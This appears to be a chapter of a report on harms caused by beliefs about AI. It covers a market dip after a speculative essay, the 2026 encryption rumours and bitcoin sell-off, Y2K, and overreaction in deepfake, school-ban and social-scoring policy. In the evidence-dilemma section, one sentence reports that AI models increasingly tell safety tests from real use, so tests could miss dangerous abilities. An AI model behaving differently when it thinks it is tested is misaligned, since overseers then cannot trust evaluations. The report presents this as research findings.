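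*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports results that point the other way. The experiment, run in late 2024, had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject.

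| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement did not make people withdraw, while the optimistic one made them slightly less willing to act. The two teams measured different things, and willingness to engage with future AI developments is vaguer than willingness to sign a particular petition. The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, so people may stay engaged if they hear about a threat together with something politics can do about it. That would fit Granulo's suggestion in LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) that telling people they can shape AI's future through democratic choices might change their beliefs about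 its effects.

Neither study shows that people have withdrawn from politics because of AI. Only about 3% of participants in the three-country study signed a petition, and when the researchers questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy preferences. A single statement may affect people much less than years of hearing that AI will take jobs, but that long-term effect would be difficult to test in an experiment.

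### If the expectations prove right

Much of the reassuring evidence in this section comes from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved quickly since. The finance chiefs answered their survey before the advances of 2026, and Klarna was disappointed with a much older chatbot than those now on sale. In November 2026, Williams reported that a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, a family of models that companies can buy. Employers therefore have good reason to expect more from AI than it delivered last year, and most forecasters have recently underestimated its progress, as a later section explains. These advances may be starting to affect jobs. Among large enterprises, the balance shifted towards job losses from AI over the past year, according to S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026*.

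If this continues, people who ignored the forecasts will be harmed too. The finance chiefs expect routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028. A school-leaver who dismisses this forecast as hype and trains for data entry could lose more than one who needlessly avoids a safe career.

People can correctly forecast what AI will be able to do without knowing when employers will need fewer workers, as the radiology case shows. A firm that correctly expects to need fewer staff in 2028 can still do harm by laying people off in 2026, because they lose two years of pay and its customers may get two years of worse service. It could instead test the AI alongside its staff, retrain some of them and let numbers fall as people leave. These steps cost little if the AI arrives later than expected. But not replacing people who leave harms the graduates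 who would have got those jobs, and counts of layoffs don't include them.

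## Market falls and public alarm set off by reports about AI

Investors can act on a belief about AI much faster than employers or students can. A firm that expects software to replace its accountants needs months to lay them off, but a shareholder can sell in seconds. Other investors then see the price fall and wonder what the seller knew, and newspapers often call the result a panic.

*Panic* is fear that makes people act without considering whether the action helps them or what it does to others. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli defined it similarly in 1954, as a loss of self-control followed by flight that is neither social nor rational. Justified alarm can look the same from outside, because sensible investors also sell quickly when they learn that a company has faked its accounts. A fast fall in prices is therefore not evidence of panic. Whether the sellers panicked depends on whether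 they had good evidence and whether selling was a proportionate response to it.

Quarantelli and later researchers found that people in disasters panic much less often than officials expect. In 2002 Lee Clarke, another sociologist, summed up five decades of this research, which showed that people in fires, floods and earthquakes rarely lose control and usually help those around them. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 2001, nearly everyone below the floors the planes hit got out, mostly in good order. In 2008 Clarke and Caron Chess argued that expecting panic can itself do harm, because officials who fear the public's reaction withhold information and leave people to guess.

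These findings may not carry over to markets. Helping a stranger in a stairwell usually requires little sacrifice, but in a falling market whoever sells first gets the best price, and sellers never meet the people still holding the asset. Quarantelli thought people were most likely to panic when they believed an escape route was closing. This happens in a bank run, because early withdrawals use up the cash available to later depositors.

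### Running from a sound bank

In Merton's example, a rumour ruins a solvent bank because depositors believe it. A run can also happen when nobody believes the rumour, as long as people expect others to believe it.

Suppose 100 people have each put $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000. The borrowers are reliable, and in a year each depositor will get $1,050. But if the bank has to sell its loans today, buyers will pay only half their value. It would then have $60,000 in all, enough to repay the first 60 people in the queue. For simplicity, assume that either everyone else stays calm or everyone else rushes to withdraw.

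| A depositor's choice | Everyone else stays calm | Everyone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | $1,000 | $600 on average |
| Wait | $1,050 | nothing |

Let *q* be the chance that the others run. Withdrawing is better when

1,000(1 − *q*) + 600*q* > 1,050(1 − *q*),

which means whenever *q* is above about 8%. A depositor who has read the bank's accounts and knows that it is sound should still join the queue if she thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbours will. By doing so she makes the run likelier, and the neighbours may be reasoning in the same way about her.

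The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. Their remedy was deposit insurance. If the government guarantees every deposit, a depositor can safely ignore a rumour whatever other depositors do. Share and bitcoin prices have no such guarantee. Correcting a rumour in private doesn't help much, since a depositor who learns the truth still has to worry about what people who haven't will do.

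### The Citrini scenario of February 2026

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%. People who once had good salaries stop paying their mortgages, and software firms default on their debts because customers can build their own programs. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in the Fortune article *People are getting fake news on their phones* that Citrini had explicitly called this a scenario and not a prediction.

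The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors also had other news to consider. The Friday before, the US Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and over the weekend Trump had announced a new worldwide tariff and then raised it from 10% to 15%. Investors in software companies were already nervous. A few weeks earlier, those companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value after Anthropic gave its Claude models new abilities.

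Shares in some companies the essay named, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell much more than the index. Tariffs don't obviously explain why a food delivery service and a credit card company did so badly, so the essay probably moved some prices. It's unclear how much of the fall in the whole index the essay caused.

Even if the story caused the entire fall, investors didn't necessarily mistake it for a forecast. If they expected shares to lose 38% in Citrini's scenario and keep their value otherwise, a 1% fall means they raised the scenario's probability by about 2.6 percentage points. An investor who had never thought about defaults on good mortgages could reasonably raise her estimate that much after reading an argument that they could happen. She could also have sold without changing her mind, like the depositor who trusted the bank.

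Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. Lichtenberg (2026) went through it point by point in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight first cited current data showing that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was fairly stable. He then argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, however fast it improves, and that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies now use. If that demand made computing more expensive than human labour for some task, he argued, firms would keep employing people to do it.

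Flight's last argument was that if AI produces more at lower cost, somebody receives the income from it, and people can buy more as prices fall. Demand would collapse as Citrini described only if wages also collapsed and the owners of AI spent almost none of their profits.

The argument about money is the strongest of these, and the economist Tyler Cowen and the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong made similar arguments. It is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would shrink while output soared, but it is less reassuring for people who live on wages. The analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed Armstrong to the early Industrial Revolution in Britain, when output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated. The job figures are weaker evidence. Advertised programming jobs had been falling since 2022, so the 11% rise started from a low level, and hiring in early 2026 can't show what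 will happen by 2028.

The damage was probably small. The day after the fall, the S&P 500 was less than 2% below its level a month earlier. Goldman Sachs estimated that week that a 10% fall in share prices, if it lasted through the second quarter, would take about half a percentage point off US economic growth in 2026. At that rate, a lasting 1% fall would take off about a twentieth of a point. Only the part of that loss caused by readers giving the essay's scenario more weight than its arguments deserved would count as belief-driven harm, and nobody has measured that part.

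### Rumours about encryption, November 2026

The alarm over encryption nine months later was larger and harder to judge, because a false rumour and a real discovery were circulating at the same time.

Much of the internet relies on two older kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to make a much larger number. Elliptic-curve cryptography serves similar purposes using different mathematics. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements known as *post-quantum* cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

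On November 16, Anthropic shared new results about lattices with several outside cryptographers, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). That assessment is by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel to which those cryptographers belong. Anthropic published nothing about the results for the next two weeks, and rumours grew. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that some people on social media claimed AI had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi tried to correct them by posting that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it did not concern RSA. His post was accurate, but it also confirmed that there was an undisclosed result.

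Other people thought AI models were about to solve P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. If the answer were yes and somebody found a fast enough method, most modern encryption would fail.

These rumours were less absurd than they would have been a year earlier. News of the Riemann hypothesis proof came out on November 20, in the middle of the two weeks, and the hypothesis is about prime numbers, which RSA also uses. The proof does not give anyone a way to break RSA, but few people outside mathematics could have known that.

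### What Anthropic published on November 30

Three of the four papers that Anthropic released on Monday, November 30, supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. None of the papers concerned RSA.

CIRG called the scale of this attack "galactic". Against even the smallest versions of the two standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer. The best attacks already known take vastly fewer steps and are still far beyond practical reach. The new attack is important because of how the number of steps grows as the lattices get bigger. An invented example shows how an attack can be a breakthrough and still be useless. Suppose the old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2 to the power *n* steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ *n*)². The new attack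 is much faster at *n* = 4,096, with 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but much slower at *n* = 256, with 2¹²⁸⁰ steps against 2²⁵⁶. The real standards fix the corresponding size at 256 and get stronger by adding more blocks of that size.

CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. Anyone who read "AI attacks post-quantum encryption" and put off the move would have made themselves less safe.

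If the scare had ended there, it would have been a simple case of a false rumour and a reassuring correction.

### The official warnings of December 2

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who runs or supplies the US government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA wrote in its press release, without naming any system, that AI companies had told the government about new findings that made some of today's encryption less secure. It called this, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat".

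On the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The press release and the joint statement are compatible. The press release was for people who guard secrets that must last for decades, and the NSA warned them that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. For such people, a weakness that nobody can use until 2035 is a significant threat today. The joint statement was about whether the public was in danger now. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) attributed the phrase "significant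 threat" to the AI companies, although it was the NSA's own judgement and also covered quantum computers.

People who knew more did little to clarify the situation. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal". He told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (posts collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in another post, which he later deleted, he suggested that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, the most common form of RSA. NIST issued one short statement late on December 3, with no technical details and no link from its home page. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that, as he understood it, the experts who knew the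 facts were sworn to secrecy. He also warned that people were confusing two separate findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on Saturday, December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | The lattice papers | The unpublished weaknesses |
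|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | the new post-quantum standards | some cryptography in use now, not the new standards |
| Danger today | none in practice | no immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
| Official advice | continue the move to post-quantum systems | move faster |

The companies added that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They would not publish their methods, but planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

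The November rumour was false as people told it. The result Kobeissi had seen was not about RSA, and there is no evidence that anybody can read RSA messages. Someone who believed in late November that AI had found a weakness in today's encryption was right, but the belief was unreasonable if their only evidence was an anonymous post. By the night of December 2, the belief had good support from three government offices and eight large technology companies that endorsed the call to move faster. Whether RSA is among the affected systems remains secret, so outsiders cannot check whether Prince exaggerated.

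### The fall in cryptocurrency prices

Investors reacted most strongly in the market for cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin had already been falling for weeks:

| Date | Price of one bitcoin | Latest news about encryption |
|---|---|---|
| November 4 | about $82,000 | none of the above |
| November 28 | $59,166 | rumours that AI had broken RSA |
| December 1 | $61,243 | lattice papers and CIRG's assessment |
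| December 5, early | below $41,000 | official warnings and Prince's posts |
| December 5, later | near $44,700, then lower again | joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |

The prices for November 28 and December 1 come from *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026). The November 28 price is an estimate based on Inquisitr's report that bitcoin had lost about half its value since November 4.

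Bitcoin owners had better reasons to worry than most people. They authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and someone who could forge those signatures could take their coins permanently. A bank can replace its encryption when its managers decide to, and can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody is in charge of bitcoin, so its users have to agree on an upgrade among themselves. The bank Standard Chartered halved its forecast for bitcoin's price in 2027 to $100,000 for this reason. The joint statement of December 5 did not mention elliptic curves, so owners could not rule out that their signatures could be forged.

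Bitcoin's price fell by about a third between December 1 and December 5. Suppose an investor thinks that bitcoin will either keep its value or become worthless because the upgrade fails. If she raises her estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 15%, the price she is willing to pay falls by about 11%. To justify a fall of a third, she would have to raise her estimate from 5% to about 36%, which is a lot to conclude from a warning that named no algorithm and reported no immediate threat.

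Borrowing explains some of the difference. Many traders borrow money to buy more bitcoin than they could otherwise afford. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $60,000 loses the whole $10,000 if the price falls by a seventh, or about 14%. The exchange sells the bitcoin before the loss reaches the borrowed money, without waiting for the trader to decide. The sale lowers the price, which may lead exchanges to sell other traders' bitcoin in the same way. In the 24 hours to early December 5, the price fell by 14% and exchanges closed $3.74 billion of positions held with borrowed money, the fifth-largest total on record according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026). These sales did not depend on what the traders believed about encryption. In an earlier wave that week, nearly nine tenths of the closed positions were bets that prices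 would rise, according to 01 Capital's *Bitcoin’s Security Scare Triggers a $3.6 Billion Liquidation Event* (2026).

The sell-off does not look much like panic in Quarantelli's sense. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that investors were selective, selling cryptocurrencies, which are hard to upgrade, and buying shares in cybersecurity companies, which would profit from the upgrades. A US official told the same reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that people did not need to hoard food. Their account of the week mentions no queues at banks or shops, so the official seems to have been trying to prevent a panic that only officials expected.

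### Which belief caused which loss

About half of bitcoin's fall since November 4 had happened by December 1, before the government said anything, and most of that half probably had little to do with AI. In EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026), the commentator Mark Moss cited record withdrawals of $6.2 billion from American bitcoin funds in November, heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready buyers. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) mentions as background that thieves had recently exploited a $6.3 billion security breach at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

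The false rumour about RSA may have contributed to the fall in the second half of November. If it had lowered the price a great deal, the price should have recovered once the papers and CIRG's assessment came out. The price rose by only 3.5%, or about $2,000 a coin, between November 28 and its peak on December 1. This is a rough test, because some investors may not have believed the correction and others may have disliked the news that RSA's replacement had a theoretical weakness of its own. Still, the small rise suggests that the rumour was a minor cause.

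The steep fall came after December 2 and followed true news. If the government and the companies had kept quiet, bitcoin would probably not have lost a third of its value that week, so by the counterfactual test the belief caused the loss, even though it was correct. But silence would not have prevented all of the loss. If the weaknesses do affect bitcoin, its price would have fallen whenever the news came out, and people who bought it in the meantime would have lost money instead of those who owned it in December.

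Some of the December fall must have come from people who thought that encryption had already collapsed. Within hours of the joint statement of December 5, which said that there was no immediate threat, investors raised the price by about 3%, from roughly $43,300 to $44,700, but by mid-afternoon the gain was gone. This small response is only weak evidence that the false belief had little effect, because the government had made the same denial three days earlier and investors who accepted it had already taken it into account. Most plausibly, true but vague news started the fall, forced sales deepened it, and false beliefs that encryption had already collapsed added an amount that nobody can separate from the rest.

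The headline losses also overstate the harm. Sabin puts the fall in the value of all cryptocurrencies at about $200 billion in 24 hours. Analysts get such figures by multiplying the change in price by the number of coins, but most owners sold nothing. Someone who held on will lose nothing if the price recovers, and someone who sold at $41,000 passed any later gain to the buyer. Traders who had borrowed were in a worse position, because their exchanges sold their coins near the lowest price and they would not benefit from a recovery.

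## Policy overreaction

Governments act on beliefs about AI more slowly than traders do, but their mistakes can last longer because a bad law may bind people for years. Opponents often describe new AI rules as panic. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to deal with any threat from AI.

Moshe Maor's *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* describes overreactions as policies that impose costs without offsetting benefits. An underreaction brings some net benefit, but less than another policy would have. A fair test of overreaction uses only the evidence available at the time, because judging by actual costs and benefits would make a flood wall an overreaction in every decade without a flood. This fits Maor's remark that a disproportionate policy is one whose *expected* costs and benefits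 don't match.

People can still disagree about a particular case because they weigh the harms differently. Someone who cares about political satire will see more harm in a deepfake law than someone who worries mainly about deceived voters. Maor also points out that governments sometimes overreact on purpose. In 2012 the head of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and the promise worked partly because it had no stated limit. Politicians may pass a severe AI law to reassure voters without sharing their fears. Any harm from that law would still result from the voters' beliefs about AI.

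### Precautions that work

It is hard to tell whether a successful precaution was needed, because no disaster happens either way. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a threat is real, and they take a precaution that would stop it nine times out of ten. If nothing happens, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the threat was real only to 47%, because a quiet outcome was likely either way. If they had done nothing and a real threat was certain to cause a disaster, the same outcome would have shown that there was no threat. The best evidence therefore comes from people who faced the same danger without the precaution. If the faster move to post-quantum encryption that the NSA urged in December 2026 succeeds, there will be no wave of stolen secrets to show that it was needed.

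### The Year 2000 problem

The usual example of this paradox is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. On January 1, 2000, hundreds of computers malfunctioned, but none caused serious disruption.

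Thomas (2017) argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that the danger from the Y2K bug was real. When Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to December 31, 1999, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. A related fault occurred at an aluminium plant on the last day of 1996, a leap year, when software that could not handle day 366 shut the plant down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the shutdown in time to override it.

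In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair but thinks much of the other work was wasteful. For less important programs he recommended "fix on failure", which means correcting a program only after it goes wrong. His best evidence is that little went wrong even for the small businesses, schools and countries that had done almost nothing to prepare. An article in The Conversation replies that software companies sent their corrections worldwide, so the unprepared benefited from other people's work. The Senate committee adds that many countries made quick repairs in the last two months of 1999 or simply set their clocks back. These replies weaken his evidence, but they also imply that some organisations could have waited for a cheaper solution.

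Neither man is neutral, since Thomas led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and Quiggin had publicly predicted a non-event. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but, as Slate noted, its report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent.

The evidence also changed before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Thomas cites an estimate of 7 billion such systems worldwide in 1996, so the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000. Checking an office microwave was therefore easier to defend in 1998 than in November 1999, although the result on January 1, 2000 was the same.

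If there was a 10% chance of severe disruption and the repairs would have prevented all of it, spending $100 billion on them made sense only if the disruption would have cost more than $1 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual US output at the time. A failure of banks and power stations could plausibly have cost that much. This rough calculation doesn't show whether the last $20 billion, spent on less important systems, was worthwhile.

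### When a policy is an overreaction

The argument that a policy overreacted to AI usually has three premises:

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The feared ability was absent, or added little to what people could already do | Cases or tests in which AI made the harm noticeably easier, cheaper or worse |
| The measure was costly | Signs that few people changed what they did, or that officials could quickly undo it |
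| Better evidence was obtainable in time | A harm that would have arrived before the evidence, or that nobody could have reversed |

Even if the first premise is true, the policy may have been reasonable, because officials may have had no way of knowing that the danger was small. The third premise addresses this possibility. If officials could have learned within a few months that the danger was small, and little would have gone wrong in the meantime, they had no good reason to pass an expensive permanent law first.

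### Marginal risk

Assessing the first premise requires an estimate of *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing means already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess this risk for AI models that anyone can download. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how serious it already is without these models and what defences exist. The analyst then presents evidence of what the models add, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete.

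They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but the new models made them much easier to produce for people without any skill. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches other software for security holes, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too.

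The second judgement, which assumed that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, has held up less well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 an AI agent had found 77% of the security holes in real software in one competition, and that criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in their operations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues still thought it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. A policy that relied on the 2024 estimate would have needed a review within two years, even if the estimate was reasonable when Kapoor and colleagues made it.

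### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier wording, which adds that it could be too late to reduce the harm at all after a sudden leap in abilities.

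The third premise can also fail, because waiting doesn't always bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a safety test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

Much depends on whether a law expires. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and fully prevents a harm that, if the threat is real, would cost $50 million a year. The chance that the threat is real is 30%, and a study will settle the question in a year. Over ten years, the expected costs are:

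| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | $150 million |
| Pass a permanent rule now | $100 million |
| Wait a year, then act only if the threat is real | $42 million |
| Pass a one-year rule, then renew it only if the threat is real | $37 million |

Acting now and waiting have nearly equal downsides, provided that someone does the research and lawmakers take the results into account. The serious mistakes are to ignore the evidence or never look for it. Rules can also help produce that evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that governments set up systems through which leading developers report information useful for research. Under uncertainty, a reporting requirement is easier to justify than a ban because it is less burdensome and better informs the next decision.

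### Election deepfakes

More people could vote in national elections in 2024 than in any earlier year, and many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the elections. That January the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 58% of American adults expected AI to increase the spread of false information in the coming election.

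In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an article from October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that a greater supply of false claims would change little because people already had access to more than they wanted. They also argued that better-looking fakes would not matter much because crude ones already satisfied people who wanted to believe them, and that personally targeted messages had only small effects.

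Later counts mostly supported them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the marginal risk framework, reviewed 78 political deepfakes from 2024 collected by Wired magazine and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 AI fakes that spread widely during Britain's general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, collected about 1,000 false claims about the US election, roughly 6% of which involved generative AI.

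Even 6% would overstate the marginal risk. If people would have made 50 of those 60 fakes with ordinary editing software, AI added only ten. But these counts leave out fakes that nobody detected or that people shared in private messages. Precautions may also have kept the numbers low, as in the Y2K case, since about twenty American states had passed laws on election deepfakes by the time of the vote.

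California provides a partial test. In September 2024 it enacted AB 2839, which prohibited knowingly spreading deceptive AI content about candidates and elections, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label, and the required label would have filled his whole screen. On October 2 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". No flood of fakes followed in the five weeks before the election. This is weak evidence, because platforms still had their own rules. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, AB 2839 because it violated freedom of speech and AB 2655 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

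AB 2839 comes close to meeting all three premises. AI had added little to the problem, the burden on political speech was heavy, and by September 2024 lawmakers could have looked at the elections already held that year in India, the European Union and Britain. Narrower measures are easier to defend. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The telecommunications regulator fined him $6 million and confirmed that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI voices. This supports Lind's view that existing laws can often deal with new tools, at least when punishment afterward is enough.

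The 2025 elections were less reassuring, though they still produced no clear case of a fake changing a result. Days before Ireland's presidential vote in October, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing her candidacy. She won with 63%. On the eve of the Buenos Aires city legislature election in May, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri telling his party's supporters to back a rival, Manuel Adorni. Adorni's list came first by less than three points, so a small shift in votes could have changed the order, but nobody has shown that the video caused one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

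Conversation with chatbots may become a bigger danger than fake video. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people talked with a chatbot that argued for one candidate before that year's Canadian and Polish elections. Opponents of the candidate moved about 10 points towards supporting the candidate on a 100-point scale. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, because most voters would be less attentive than the volunteers. But laws against deepfakes would not address this form of persuasion, because it doesn't depend on faked media.

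### School bans on ChatGPT

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Los Angeles had already blocked it while officials assessed the risks, and most Australian states also blocked it in their public schools. In May the head of New York's schools, David Banks, lifted the restriction and wrote that the technology's potential had been overlooked because of "knee-jerk fear". Australia's education ministers agreed in October to allow such tools from 2024.

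The fear behind the bans was partly right, although their reversal makes them look foolish. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues later gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% worse in an exam they took without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The fear of a surge in cheating has less support. In surveys by Stanford researchers, 60% to 70% of American high school students admitted to cheating recently, about the same share as before ChatGPT.

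So the first premise does not hold for learning, and the second is doubtful because the bans took little effort to impose and were easy to reverse. They were also weak, since a student with a phone could use ChatGPT on the way home. The block therefore mainly affected students who had only a school computer. The officials' clearest mistake was to overestimate the block, which could not keep most students away from the tool. The bans were defensible as temporary measures during an assessment, and New York's lasted only about four months. A longer ban would have delayed lessons on how to use the tools well.

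### The EU ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

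China has no national score for each citizen, although many Europeans associate social scoring with China and imagine that AI there watches everybody and gives each person a single number. Researchers such as Jeremy Daum at Yale and Vincent Brussee, then at the Berlin institute MERICS, have described a patchwork of official records and blacklists that deals largely with companies and with people who ignore court judgments. The blacklists can do harm, for instance by stopping people from buying plane tickets. Some towns experimented with points for good behaviour, but these schemes varied widely, and officials often kept the scores by hand.

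The mistaken picture probably helped make the ban popular, but it is harder to show that the ban was based on it. The Act's justification doesn't mention China and relies on dignity, equality and the danger of excluding groups of people. Europe also had its own examples. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the Act. The Commission's later guidance on the ban gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the chance of fraud from details such as a spouse's nationality.

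Harmful scoring was already happening in Europe, with fairly simple software, so lawmakers would probably have passed a similar ban on social scoring even if they had known exactly how China's system worked. How much of a burden the ban imposes is uncertain. Its core restricts little, because few organisations were planning a general score for citizens, but banks and insurers may spend money finding out whether their ordinary ratings fall under it. The Chinese example may have done more harm by making social scoring seem foreign, since an official who pictures cameras and a national score may not recognise the problem in a benefits office's spreadsheet.

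### Underreaction to sexual deepfakes in South Korea

Officials can also dismiss an AI ability that turns out to matter. In March 2020 a committee of South Korea's National Assembly discussed a bill to punish people who made sexual deepfakes. A senior court official told the committee that teenagers often did such things on their computers, and a lawmaker asked whether the law should reach people who made the images for their own enjoyment. The Assembly made it a crime to produce the images in order to spread them. Possessing or watching them remained legal, and a maker could escape punishment by denying any plan to share them.

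The evidence at the time supported more concern. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were pornographic. About a quarter of the people in the pornographic videos were South Korean musicians. The tools were also becoming easier to use. By 2020 a program on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, according to research that Kapoor and colleagues cite.

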